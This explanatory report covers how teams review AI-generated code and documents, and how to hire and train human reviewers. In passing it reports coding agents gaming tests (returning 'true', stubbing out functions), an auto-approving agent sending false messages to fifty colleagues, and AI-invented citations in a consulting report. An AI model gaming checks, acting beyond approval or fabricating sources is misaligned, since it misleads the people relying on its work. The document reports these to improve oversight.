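Opinions differ on whether a formal review policy makes changes wait longer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on whether the policy covers every change or only the risky ones. Suppose a reviewer can clear 4 drafts a day and receives 3, with an average turnaround of one day. If a new checklist makes every review 25% longer, capacity falls to 3.2 a day and turnaround rises to five days. If the policy also lets a third of the drafts through on automatic checks alone, only 2 a day reach the reviewer and turnaround falls to about 0.8 days. The real gain would probably be smaller,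 because the drafts that skip review are likely to be the quickest to review.

All of this is what practitioners argue. Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed and did not test any of its links. They also warn that their material over-represents early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of it.

### Six teams compared

Some teams have described their own arrangements in more detail. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) covers an internal product at OpenAI, and *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) covers a small team at the software company StrongDM. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) is about a Microsoft team that built an AI assistant for office work. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) is about Google Cloud's Office of the CTO.

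The other two teams moved existing software to the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) covers GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent.

| Team | People | What people still checked | What replaced the rest | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
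| OpenAI | 3, later 7 | Priorities, acceptance criteria and results | AI reviewers, tests and automatic rules | About a million lines in five months |
| StrongDM | 3 | No code | Scenarios judged by AI | No defect figures |
| Microsoft | 9 | Riskier changes and disagreements between checks | Automated checks and AI reviewers | 1,211 pull requests merged in one day |
| Google Cloud | Not given | Design and the riskier parts of changes | Tests, style checkers and AI-written guides | No before-and-after figures |
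| Bun | 1 | The translation guide, the AI reviewers' work and much of the code | Existing tests and two AI reviewers per change | 11 days, 19 known regressions |
| GitHub | 1 lead engineer, plus teammates | Pull requests | Automated tests | Over 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks |

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and GitHub sell the kinds of AI tools their teams used, and Anthropic owns Bun, which its model rewrote. Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists big rewrites at Shopify, X, Bun, Discord and GitHub, but a rewrite that a company quietly abandoned would probably not appear on such a list. These cases are therefore better evidence of what a team can do than of what usually happens.

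### Making human review optional

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, produced about 1,500 merged pull requests in five months, or 3.5 a day for each engineer. These totalled a million lines, or about 670 per pull request. At Fagan's inspection rate of 150 lines an hour, each engineer would have needed over 15 hours a day to read everything, though some of the lines were documentation.

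As output grew, human quality checking became the team's bottleneck, so the engineers gave Codex more ways to check its own work. It could start the app, click through it, read its logs, and record one video of a bug and another of the repaired version. Agents also reviewed each other's changes, and human review became optional. The engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results.

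The code still needed human judgement. Agents copied poor patterns already in the codebase, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled agents to find violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The team lets most changes merge with few compulsory checks. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same approach would be irresponsible if they produced less. High output does mean that waiting delays more work, but it doesn't reduce the harm an error can do. The product's users were mostly OpenAI employees, who could report a fault and wait for a fix. A team changing payroll software just as quickly would still need stricter checks.

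Böckeler's *Harness Engineering* (2026) objects that the team's methods keep the code tidy without verifying that the product does what it should. This objection is slightly too strong, since Codex did operate the app to confirm its fixes. But Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults these checks found or missed, and acknowledges that nobody knows how coherent the design will remain over several years. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

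McCarthy's team at StrongDM banned people from writing or reviewing code. Its AI agents soon began passing narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team replaced many of the tests with scenarios, which describe a user completing a whole task. It often kept the scenarios outside the codebase so that the agents couldn't rewrite them. It then estimated what share of the agents' attempts at the scenarios would probably satisfy the user, often using an AI system as the judge.

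To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira. These copies also need checking, because if the copy of Slack contains the same misunderstanding as the product, the product will pass every scenario and then fail with the real Slack. The approach is also expensive, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

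Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, saw the team demonstrate the system, which is some outside evidence that it ran, but there is no outside evidence about how often its products fail. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the problem of responsibility. If no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copied service, it is hard to trace a failure to anyone who looked at the work.

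### Rewriting a program that already works

Bun was about 535,000 lines of code in another language, Zig. Sumner rewrote it over 11 days in May 2026, using up to 64 copies of Claude at once, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

The review relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the new version. On one platform, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two AI reviewers also examined each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find reasons it was wrong.

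Sumner supervised this process more than the individual lines, though that included reading much of the old and new code side by side. When some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, since a skipped test can look like a passed one.

The rewrite passed every test on all six platforms but still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the released version, so the program worked for developers but failed for users. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the limit. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19.

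Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that Bun still hadn't included the merged code in a numbered release by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Open pull requests from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, about 67 a day. This growth suggests that people couldn't keep up, unless many of the pull requests were duplicates or unfinished. However, Anthropic had included the new version in its coding tool Claude Code since June, and Willison found signs of it in an installed copy.

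GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime in Rust more gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team divided the work into 128 pull requests, used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub led the project, and teammates reviewed the work. Agents wrote most of the code, for about $120,000. Toub argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

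The 128 pull requests contained over 800,000 lines, an average of more than 6,000 each. Reviewing one of that size would take about 42 hours at Fagan's rate, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of the new code. The teammates who reviewed it may have concentrated on the parts most likely to go wrong, but their approval can't have meant that they had checked each pull request as thoroughly as they would a 200-line change.

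Developers have been able to pay closer attention to smaller rewrites. Danjou describes moving a command-line tool from Python to Rust in linked pull requests of a few hundred lines, each short enough to review in one sitting. Agents could have generated the code in a few days, but the project took about three weeks. Willison quotes an account of porting part of the Ladybird web browser, in which a developer directed agents through hundreds of small prompts. The work produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and the new code's output had to match the old code's exactly.

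In all these projects, the old program defined the correct behaviour. For Bun, people only had to decide whether the new version did the same thing as the old one. A team that asks agents for a new payroll feature has no old version to compare it with, so these rewrites provide little evidence that the team could review the feature just as lightly.

### Saving people's attention for risky changes

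On 21 October 2026, the nine engineers in Brekelmans's account merged 1,211 pull requests, an average of about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes per engineer in an eight-hour day. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change. The engineers concentrated on riskier changes, effects on the live product, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

Disagreement between checks is a sensible reason to ask for human review, but it can't reveal an error that every check misses. The pull request total is also a poor measure of how much the team achieved, since the same work can be divided into ten pull requests or a hundred. 21 October may also have been an unusually busy day.

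Boonstra's team at Google Cloud kept human approval but tried to make it quicker, after work was stopped by an enormous pull request that no single reviewer could understand. When the team split it up, one part couldn't merge without a second, which needed a third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main version of the code was broken.

Reviewers on that team can now approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids 12-hour waits between time zones. They comment less on the style of disposable code and more on design. Each pull request also comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. The guide should save reading time, but it could steer reviewers away from a problem the AI system missed.

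Boonstra also describes "approval fatigue", in which developers who get a stream of tiny requests start clicking "Approve" by reflex. The team introduced quiet hours to keep requests out of evenings and weekends. There are no figures on whether this made developers more careful.

Reviewing finished code can't prevent every kind of damage. During a routine update, one of the team's agents was running in a mode that approved its actions automatically. It clicked a button it had just created, connected to an outdated email agent, and sent false messages to fifty colleagues. The remedy was a permission check before an agent uses any tool.

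### A consulting report with invented sources

The care-home analyst's work is closer to a failure at Deloitte's Australian firm. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the federal employment department. An academic had noticed that the report cited nonexistent publications and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system.

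Catching these errors needed almost no expert judgement, because looking up a reference is a check against a known answer. At three minutes each, a junior colleague could check 30 references in an hour and a half. Senior approval of a report doesn't guarantee that anyone has opened its sources, so a firm needs to assign somebody to check them.

### Which working practices have been tested?

Much of the advice in these accounts overlaps, but there is far less evidence about which parts of it work.

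**Smaller changes.** In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) describes how maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had time to review it. The older Microsoft data also support small changes, since reviewers' comments were less useful when a change touched 20 or more files. This is a correlation, though, and large changes may simply be harder. Splitting a large change can also add delay. If four linked changes each wait a day for approval and reviewers take them strictly in order, the work takes four days instead of one.

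Osmani recommends that whoever submits a pull request state its purpose, show proof that it works, give its risk level, identify the parts AI wrote, and name one or two places that need human attention. Osmani says the most successful teams have converged on this format but does not compare them with other teams. For the care-home brief, the proof could be source links. Lijo predicts that these links would reduce escaped errors, but the prediction has not yet been tested. Proof can mislead if an agent both chooses the test and reports the result.

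**Review graded by risk.** Osmani would require a person to examine any change that affects logins, payments, secrets or data from untrusted sources. Whether this catches more errors depends on how well the grading identifies the changes that contain them. Suppose hurried reviewers catch 40% of serious errors when they read everything, but would catch 80% of those in the riskiest tenth of changes if they read only that tenth. Grading then catches more serious errors overall if that tenth contains more than half of them.

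The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best test of this idea, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it is stronger evidence for giving risky cases extra review than for skipping review of the rest. The software teams don't report what share of their serious errors were in changes they had graded as risky.

The type of task may be a rough guide to risk. According to daily.dev, Microsoft's .NET team had a success rate of 84.7% for its coding agent's pull requests that cleaned up or removed code, and 54.5% for those meant to improve performance. But these rates measure only whether the team accepted the changes, and an accepted change can still contain a serious error.

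**A named owner.** Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample argue that people review more carefully when they can't blame the AI for a mistake. This is plausible, but no study described here tests it on AI-written code. A named owner still needs time to read each change. At Microsoft, each of the nine engineers would have owned about 135 changes on that October day.

**Limits on work in progress.** A team can cap the number of open changes, so that when the cap is reached, authors have to wait or help with reviewing before they start another. For the team described earlier, which merges 12 changes a day and has 60 open, a cap of 24 would cut the average time a change stays open from five days to two. The cap alone wouldn't increase output, which would stay at 12 changes a day.

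A cap on open changes could still prevent some waste. On Boonstra's team, several developers sometimes changed the same file within an hour, and the resulting conflicts created more work. Such conflicts should be less common with fewer changes open. This argument rests on arithmetic and one team's experience, and no study described here compares teams with and without a cap. The cap also has to include drafts that agents have finished but nobody has submitted, or the queue will build up before review begins.

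## Hiring people for evaluative judgement

All these arrangements need people who can tell a good draft from a bad one, and AI has made them harder to identify. An applicant's code or writing used to reveal something about their judgement, but they can now get good work from an AI system without understanding it. *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (Jenney, 2026) describes interviews at an AI start-up where candidates could use AI without limit. About 20% couldn't explain how their own solutions worked, including one who couldn't explain the first line of a correct program.

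### What employers have changed

GitLab, which makes tools for software teams, already tested engineering candidates on review by having them examine a prepared merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), comment on its faults and fix them. In April 2026, its *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* proposed a redesign because AI assistants could find 90–99% of common code issues, so someone who merely operated one could produce a passable review. GitLab doesn't explain where that figure comes from, and "common" issues probably exclude faults that only someone who knows what the code is for would notice.

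The group wanted to keep a review exercise, mainly to assess written communication, and add two live sessions of about an hour each. Candidates would use GitLab's AI assistant to design and build something new, then add a feature to an unfamiliar codebase. The group planned to run at least three pilot interviews and aimed to finish in mid-May.

By July, GitLab's *Working Groups* did not list the group as either active or past. GitLab's *Engineering Hiring*, updated in October, describes a different change. GitLab is trying a new process, only in India, in which candidates for general roles take a test at home from the assessment company CodeSignal and then have interviews. Candidates for specialised roles still go through the "classic" merge-request process. GitLab doesn't say whether the new process came out of the working group's proposal.

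The design software company Canva began requiring AI in its engineering interviews in 2025. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that AI tools could answer Canva's old computer science questions in seconds, so the company replaced them with vaguer problems, such as building a control system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport. Interviewers look at whether candidates clarify the requirements and find faults in the AI's code. Writing from an interviewer's perspective in *AI Interview Success*, Hörnlund (2025) warns candidates against accepting AI output quickly to finish more features.

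Newton says that candidates with little AI experience often struggled because they lacked the judgement to guide the AI. They may also have struggled because they didn't know the tools, which an employer could teach them after hiring. An employer who can't tell these causes apart in an interview may turn away good reviewers.

Johnson (2026) reports in *How to Evaluate Engineers in the AI Era* that Karat, which sells technical interviews, had trouble keeping its tasks difficult because AI models learned to solve some of them before any candidate had tried them. Karat now scores how candidates work, including what they do when the AI's suggestion is wrong, and marks the moments in the recording that support each score. Clients can check the evidence for a score, but this doesn't show that high scorers do better in the job.

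Anthropic's performance engineers had the same trouble when hiring. Over 1,000 candidates have taken their take-home test, which involves making code run faster on a simulated chip and allows AI. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. Hume switched to unusual programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve, but these resemble the job less than the old test. The engineers now spend much of their time debugging difficult problems and working out how to verify that systems are correct. Hume found this work hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

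Cawley (2026) reports that another Anthropic manager has stopped giving coding interviews. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, points out that this change applies to one team, although many reports presented it as company policy.

Google's experiment is closer to a review test. According to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, the company planned to let some candidates use an AI assistant while they looked for bugs and possible improvements in existing code. Meta has introduced an interview in which candidates work on a codebase with AI, and it grades them on four criteria, including verification. Tessl's *Hiring in the AI Era*, an overview by a software vendor, calls such formats "early and unproven".

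Many employers have changed less. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the interview company CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders didn't allow AI in interviews and assessments. *The LLM Gap in Staff+ Interviews* (Beckett, 2026) describes three months of interviews for senior infrastructure jobs. None allowed AI, and nobody asked how Beckett decided when to use it, though interviewers repeatedly asked about judgement in business and technical trade-offs.

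### Asking candidates to audit a draft

Some interviewers give candidates an AI draft and ask what is wrong with it. *When AI Writes the Code, What Skills Are Employers Hiring For?* (Ewing, 2026) describes a 35-minute version. Candidates spend five minutes identifying the main constraint on a system, then 20 minutes examining an AI-written program that works but has a hidden flaw, such as a memory leak that appears only under heavy use. In the last ten minutes, they choose one problem to fix and justify leaving the rest.

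Making candidates choose is useful because a reviewer has to distinguish serious faults from trivial ones. But Ewing tells them in advance that the program passes its tests and will fail in production. A candidate could recite the usual causes of failure without understanding the code, and the exercise doesn't test whether they would approve a sound program. Ewing also sells a tool that automates this interview.

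Other teams use looser versions. LeadDev's *How to hire engineers for strong judgment and taste* (2026) reports that the software company Superhuman asks candidates to assess the strengths and weaknesses of code they wrote with AI. Schmidt's *Hiring Developers When the AI Writes the Code* (2026) recommends giving candidates an AI system and a tangled piece of the company's own code, then watching whether they read the AI's output.

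Giving candidates a flawed draft tests whether they can find faults, but not whether they would notice that the request itself was wrong. *A proposal* suggests having one AI system play a customer while the candidate builds something with another. The candidate has to work out what the customer needs, including constraints the customer doesn't mention. For the care-home brief, an AI system could play the director and mention the council contracts only if asked what the brief is for. The employer would have to decide the facts in advance, so that every candidate could discover the same ones.

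All these employers were hiring people to build software as well as judge it. Other fields have people whose job is to check work, such as fact-checkers at magazines and reviewers from outside the team on major financial audits. Their employers could use the same kind of test with different drafts.

### Designing a review test

Suppose the charity wants to hire another analyst to review AI-written briefs. It gives each candidate an hour, the official wage tables, the staffing records and three short briefs containing 30 numbered statements, ten of which are wrong. Candidates mark each statement as sound or wrong, give a one-line reason for each one they mark wrong, and decide whether each brief is fit to send.

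An AI system should write the briefs in response to a real request, so they have the usual polish of AI writing. The planted errors should vary, because people who are good at spotting one kind may miss another. They could include last year's wage rate, a total that doesn't add up, a home counted twice and a claim that its source doesn't support. Candidates can't flag a statement that isn't there, so the charity should also tell them what the director is deciding, ask what is missing and score that answer separately.

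One brief should contain no planted errors, to show whether the candidate can approve good work. Two colleagues should check its statements first, because if they miss a real error, a candidate who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm.

Interviewers disagree about take-home tests and time limits. Ewing rejects take-home tests because a candidate with plenty of time and an expensive AI subscription can submit excellent work without understanding it. Hume prefers them because engineers can work as they usually do, and shortened the test from four hours to two mainly to make it easier to schedule. GitLab's working group opposed using time pressure to test people. The charity could time several current analysts on the test and set a limit that lets most of them finish comfortably.

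The charity should also give the test to a current AI model. If the model finds nine of the ten errors, any candidate who pastes the briefs into it will also find nine. The charity could ban AI, or it could replace those nine errors with ones the model misses and give every candidate access to the same model. It would need to repeat this check whenever a better model came out.

The reasons candidates give show whether they understood an error or flagged it by luck. A candidate who writes "this is last year's rate" has found the error, while one who writes "this looks high" may have guessed. Two people should score the reasons separately, then compare marks. If a candidate gives a convincing reason for flagging a statement that was meant to be correct, the scorers should check whether the candidate is right.

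### Why false alarms count

Asha and Ben both take the test. Asha flags 8 of the 10 errors but also 8 of the 20 sound statements. Ben flags 7 errors and only 2 sound statements.

A measure called d′ ("d prime") combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. Someone who flags statements at random has a d′ of about 0. Asha's is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1, and Ben's is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. Ben is better at telling wrong statements from sound ones, even though he finds fewer errors.

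The difference grows when errors are less common than in the test. This table applies their rates to 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 40 | 35 |
| Sound statements flagged | 380 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 27% |

If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, Asha's extra flags take about 24 hours and catch five more errors. That could still be worthwhile if each missed error causes ten hours of work. But Ben could flag more readily if the charity explained how much work a missed error causes. With a d′ of 1.8, he could catch 80% of errors, as Asha does, while flagging only about 17% of sound statements, or about 160 false alarms instead of her 380.

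This calculation assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound statements as for wrong ones, and that the rates from the test carry over to the job. In the experiments on rare targets, people flagged less when there was less to find, so both candidates would probably miss a larger share of errors in everyday work, where errors are rarer.

### What ten planted errors can't show

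Ten errors are too few to measure a candidate's hit rate precisely. Ben found 70% of them, but the 95% interval for Ben's true hit rate runs from 35% to 93%. If two candidates would each find 70% of errors in the long run, one will find at least two more errors than the other in 46% of such tests.

The estimates of d′ are just as rough. Ben's 95% interval is about 0.7 to 2.9 and Asha's is about 0.1 to 2.1. With no prior reason to favour either, there is about an 82% chance that Ben really is better at telling the two kinds of statement apart. That is useful if the charity has to choose one of them, but it doesn't justify a strict pass mark of seven errors found.

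For a gap of this size to be statistically significant, each candidate would have to judge about 46 wrong statements and 92 sound ones. At two minutes a statement, this would take over four and a half hours. A shorter test could be one part of the decision, alongside questions about how the candidate has handled past drafts.

All these figures also depend on there being a correct answer. In the TASTE study, researchers initially agreed on the better of two proposals only about half the time, so a candidate who disagrees with one interviewer about which idea is better isn't necessarily wrong.

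### Is scepticism a useful signal?

Ewing argues that testing verification skills will select junior engineers who are "naturally skeptical". Tessl quotes a hiring manager who rejects people who don't use AI at all, but who calls pushing back on AI output the strongest signal in a candidate.

But the participants in the emissions experiment who were wary of AI also rejected more correct figures. An employer that rewards objections will also teach candidates to object. Canva tells applicants in advance that it wants them to review AI output critically, so some may criticise good code to impress.

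Including sound statements in the test exposes candidates who flag too much. The employer can then hire for the ability to tell sound statements from flawed ones (d′), and adjust how readily the new reviewer flags by explaining how much harm each kind of mistake does. Nobody has shown that reviewers can keep to that adjustment over months of mostly good drafts, but an attitude questionnaire wouldn't test this either.

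### What research on selection suggests

Researchers measure a hiring method's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. *A proposal* cites a 2022 analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which found a validity of .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way.

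If scores and performance are normally distributed, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better performer about 64% of the time with a structured interview (validity .42) and 56% of the time with an unstructured one (validity .19). Structure helps, but even in a good interview the higher scorer is often the weaker performer.

A review test is a work sample, in which applicants do part of the job. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity of work samples at .33, which means that the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better performer about 61% of the time. That average covers many occupations and mostly predates AI drafts, so a particular review test could do better or worse. Still, the average suggests that making an interview resemble the job isn't enough to make it a good predictor.

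Forecasting tournaments select people by their track record. From 2011, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had thousands of volunteers estimate the chances of world events in a competition funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each year it put the most accurate 2% into special teams, and these "superforecasters" went on to outperform the others. Working with other good forecasters helped them, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

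The method works because each person answers many questions and events eventually show who was right. An employer could build a similar record by planting errors in work that interns or people on probation are asked to check. After 120 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate of someone who had found 70% would be about 62% to 78%, much narrower than after ten. But this record would cover only errors with known answers.

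Some companies already use internships as long trials. *A proposal* reports that Shopify has expanded its internships from about 100 a year to over 1,000, and that Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. It argues that this approach is slow, expensive and out of reach for start-ups, which usually have only a few hours with each candidate.

### Whether anyone has validated these interviews

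No employer or vendor described here reports comparing scores on an AI-review interview with later job performance. Newton says Canva's interviews provide "strong predictive signals" but gives no figures. Hume says Anthropic's original test "proved predictive", citing as evidence an early top scorer who soon found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the company's best engineers, who had done well on the test straight out of university. But that test measured skill at making code faster, and the company couldn't see how the people it rejected would have performed.

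Validating a test properly would take more hires than most teams make. Suppose test scores correlate .42 with job performance among all applicants, but the scores of those hired vary only half as much because the employer chose high scorers. The correlation among those hired would then be about .23, and the employer would need about 150 of them for an 80% chance of detecting it. Karat could reach that number by combining results from several clients, if they all measured performance the same way.

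Testing current staff would be quicker. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* reports that Meta asked employees to volunteer for mock interviews in which they could use AI. An employer doing the same could compare the volunteers' scores with the number of errors they missed in past reviews, adjusted for the amount and difficulty of the work. Staff already know the company's systems, so their scores may not be comparable with applicants'. But if the best reviewers scored no higher than the worst, the employer would have good reason to doubt the test.

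## Training reviewers and keeping up the supply of them

A charity that can't hire a proven reviewer has to train one. Education researchers have proposed ways to teach people to judge work. Airports use a more repetitive kind of training, in which security staff practise finding planted threats.

### Methods from education research

Tai and colleagues proposed five methods in 2018: examples, rubrics, self-assessment, peer review and feedback. Bearman and colleagues have since adapted all five to AI.

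At the charity, a trainee could start by ranking four old briefs and comparing the ranking with the director's. Sadler recommended showing students several examples of the same standard, because good work can take different forms. A trainee who has seen only one good brief may mistake its layout for the standard.

A rubric lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes good and poor performance on each. Trainees can help to write one, which makes them discuss what matters. They can then use it to assess their own briefs and, after that, each other's. Bearman and colleagues warn that scoring criteria one by one can miss a work's overall quality. Feedback should address the trainees' judgement as well as their work. If a brief contained a wrong total, a senior analyst would point it out and also discuss why the trainee had thought the brief was ready to send.

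Students can judge an AI system's output, judge how well they used the system, or ask it to assess their own judgements. For example, a trainee could score an AI-written brief, ask an AI system to score it too, and examine the differences. This is useful even if the system is wrong, and a trainee can argue with it without offending a senior colleague. But the system may change its score to agree with the trainee, and trainees who ask for its score before giving their own get little practice.

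Bearman and colleagues report no trial of these proposals. *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on their work, describes the difficulties undergraduates had applying their knowledge of writing to AI-generated text. General lessons in good writing may therefore not be enough.

### Does a lesson about AI help?

A quicker approach is to explain how AI systems work and where they fail. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this on 36 pupils in their final year of school in Estonia. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The first group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the second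 spent 0.9 minutes.

Each pupil then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The rise in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. If both estimates are accurate, the lesson made pupils reject more than two extra correct answers for every extra wrong one. Their ability to tell right and wrong answers apart, measured by d′, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4.

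The design may exaggerate the harm. Pupils who declined ChatGPT's answer had to solve the puzzle themselves, so some may have declined because they wanted to try it. The results also suggest that pupils lacked maths skill more than suspicion. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times. A better understanding of ChatGPT wouldn't have helped them much with the maths.

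A longer lesson worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied pupils using AI for science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of the 116 pupils attended a two-hour workshop on AI's failures and some practical habits. They asked follow-up questions more often than the others (59% against 28%) and judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct. The gains were modest, and asking a follow-up question doesn't necessarily expose a mistake.

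Telling people to be sceptical seems less promising. Paderborn University reports experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI system whose advice gradually got worse. Encouraging distrust didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Knowing about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which users with more AI literacy overestimated their performance more than novices did. Employers should therefore judge a course by the errors people find and the false alarms they raise afterwards, not by how well informed they feel.

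### What airports learned from planted threats

Airport screeners decide from X-ray images whether each bag is safe. In *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues followed 97 screeners who trained for about 20 minutes a week over eight months. The training software showed them images of bags with and without threats, told them whether each answer was right, and gave them harder images as they improved.

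Screeners got much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, especially when the threat was a bomb. They also responded faster. Michel and colleagues withheld the scores for security reasons but attributed the gain mainly to a higher hit rate rather than fewer false alarms.

They had no comparison group. But screeners at one European airport spent about the same time on a less varied program that didn't adapt to their performance, and showed no improvement after six months. This suggests that the quality of practice matters, and that people don't improve just by retaking the same test.

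Training can teach people a quite narrow skill. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 young adults who learned to spot knives in X-ray images, but whose improvement didn't carry over to knives of different sizes. Michel and colleagues cite evidence that training on some guns and bombs did help screeners find similar ones they hadn't seen, but this didn't work for knives.

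Airports also insert false threats into images of passengers' real bags. If a screener flags a bag, the system immediately shows whether its image contained a planted threat. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners over four years. The screeners' average hit rate rose to around 90%, but this doesn't prove that the planted images trained them. They may have improved through other training or experience, or recognised images they had seen before.

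The scores did predict performance on a more realistic test, in which people tried to smuggle weapons or fake bombs through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. By the study's estimates, a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images would catch about 85%. Screeners did better on planted images than in the smuggling tests, so a score of 90% on the images wouldn't mean that a screener found 90% of real threats.

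### Planting errors or adding a second reader

A team that pays two people to read every draft could instead have one person read each draft and use the time saved for practice with planted errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a similar exchange using a simplified image-search task meant to resemble finding tumours. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third reviewed their disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and a second reviewed the first person's decisions. The single searcher also saw many extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%.

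With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in the ability to tell targets from harmless shapes, and recommended against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 34 volunteers, who weren't radiologists, so the result is a weak reason for a team to keep double reading. But it does show that people can find more errors after seeing planted ones because they have become more willing to flag things.

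The effect of a short run of frequent targets tends to fade within a few dozen images. Planting errors may therefore have two uses, as a temporary reminder that errors exist and as practice at recognising particular kinds of error. The practice needs feedback and takes longer.

Screening differs from reviewing a brief in other ways. A screener knows which objects are forbidden, while an analyst may have to look up a rule, and the most serious fault may be something the brief leaves out. A screener also checks far more items, and can inspect hundreds of bags in a shift. If an analyst reviewed 40 briefs a month and the charity planted errors in 2.9% of them, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the analyst would take about seven years to see 100 briefs with planted errors.

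### A monthly routine for three reviewers

Suppose the charity has three analysts who review briefs. Each month, they take turns setting a test for the other two. The setter plants errors in copies of old briefs, using the same format as the hiring test, with 30 statements, ten of them wrong, to check in about an hour. The setter also plants two errors in each reviewer's live work, where errors are less common and reviewers aren't expecting a test.

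Each reviewer takes the test in eight months of the year and so sees 96 planted errors, close to the 100 that Buser and colleagues found sufficient for a rough comparison of screeners. One month's score is far too imprecise to use for rewarding or punishing anyone, and even a year's score is better suited to coaching.

The setter should score the answers, including any sound statements the reviewers flagged, and then spend half an hour discussing them. Before hearing the results, each reviewer should estimate the chance that each brief still contains an error. If a reviewer's estimates average 10% but a third of the briefs still contain an error, the reviewer trusts the briefs or their own checks too much.

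A missed error is more useful if the reviewer can explain what happened.

| What the reviewer did | What to practise |
|---|---|
| Never opened the source | Deciding which claims to look up |
| Saw the right figure but kept the AI's | Recording the evidence before deciding |
| Didn't know the rule | The rule, with examples of correct and incorrect use |
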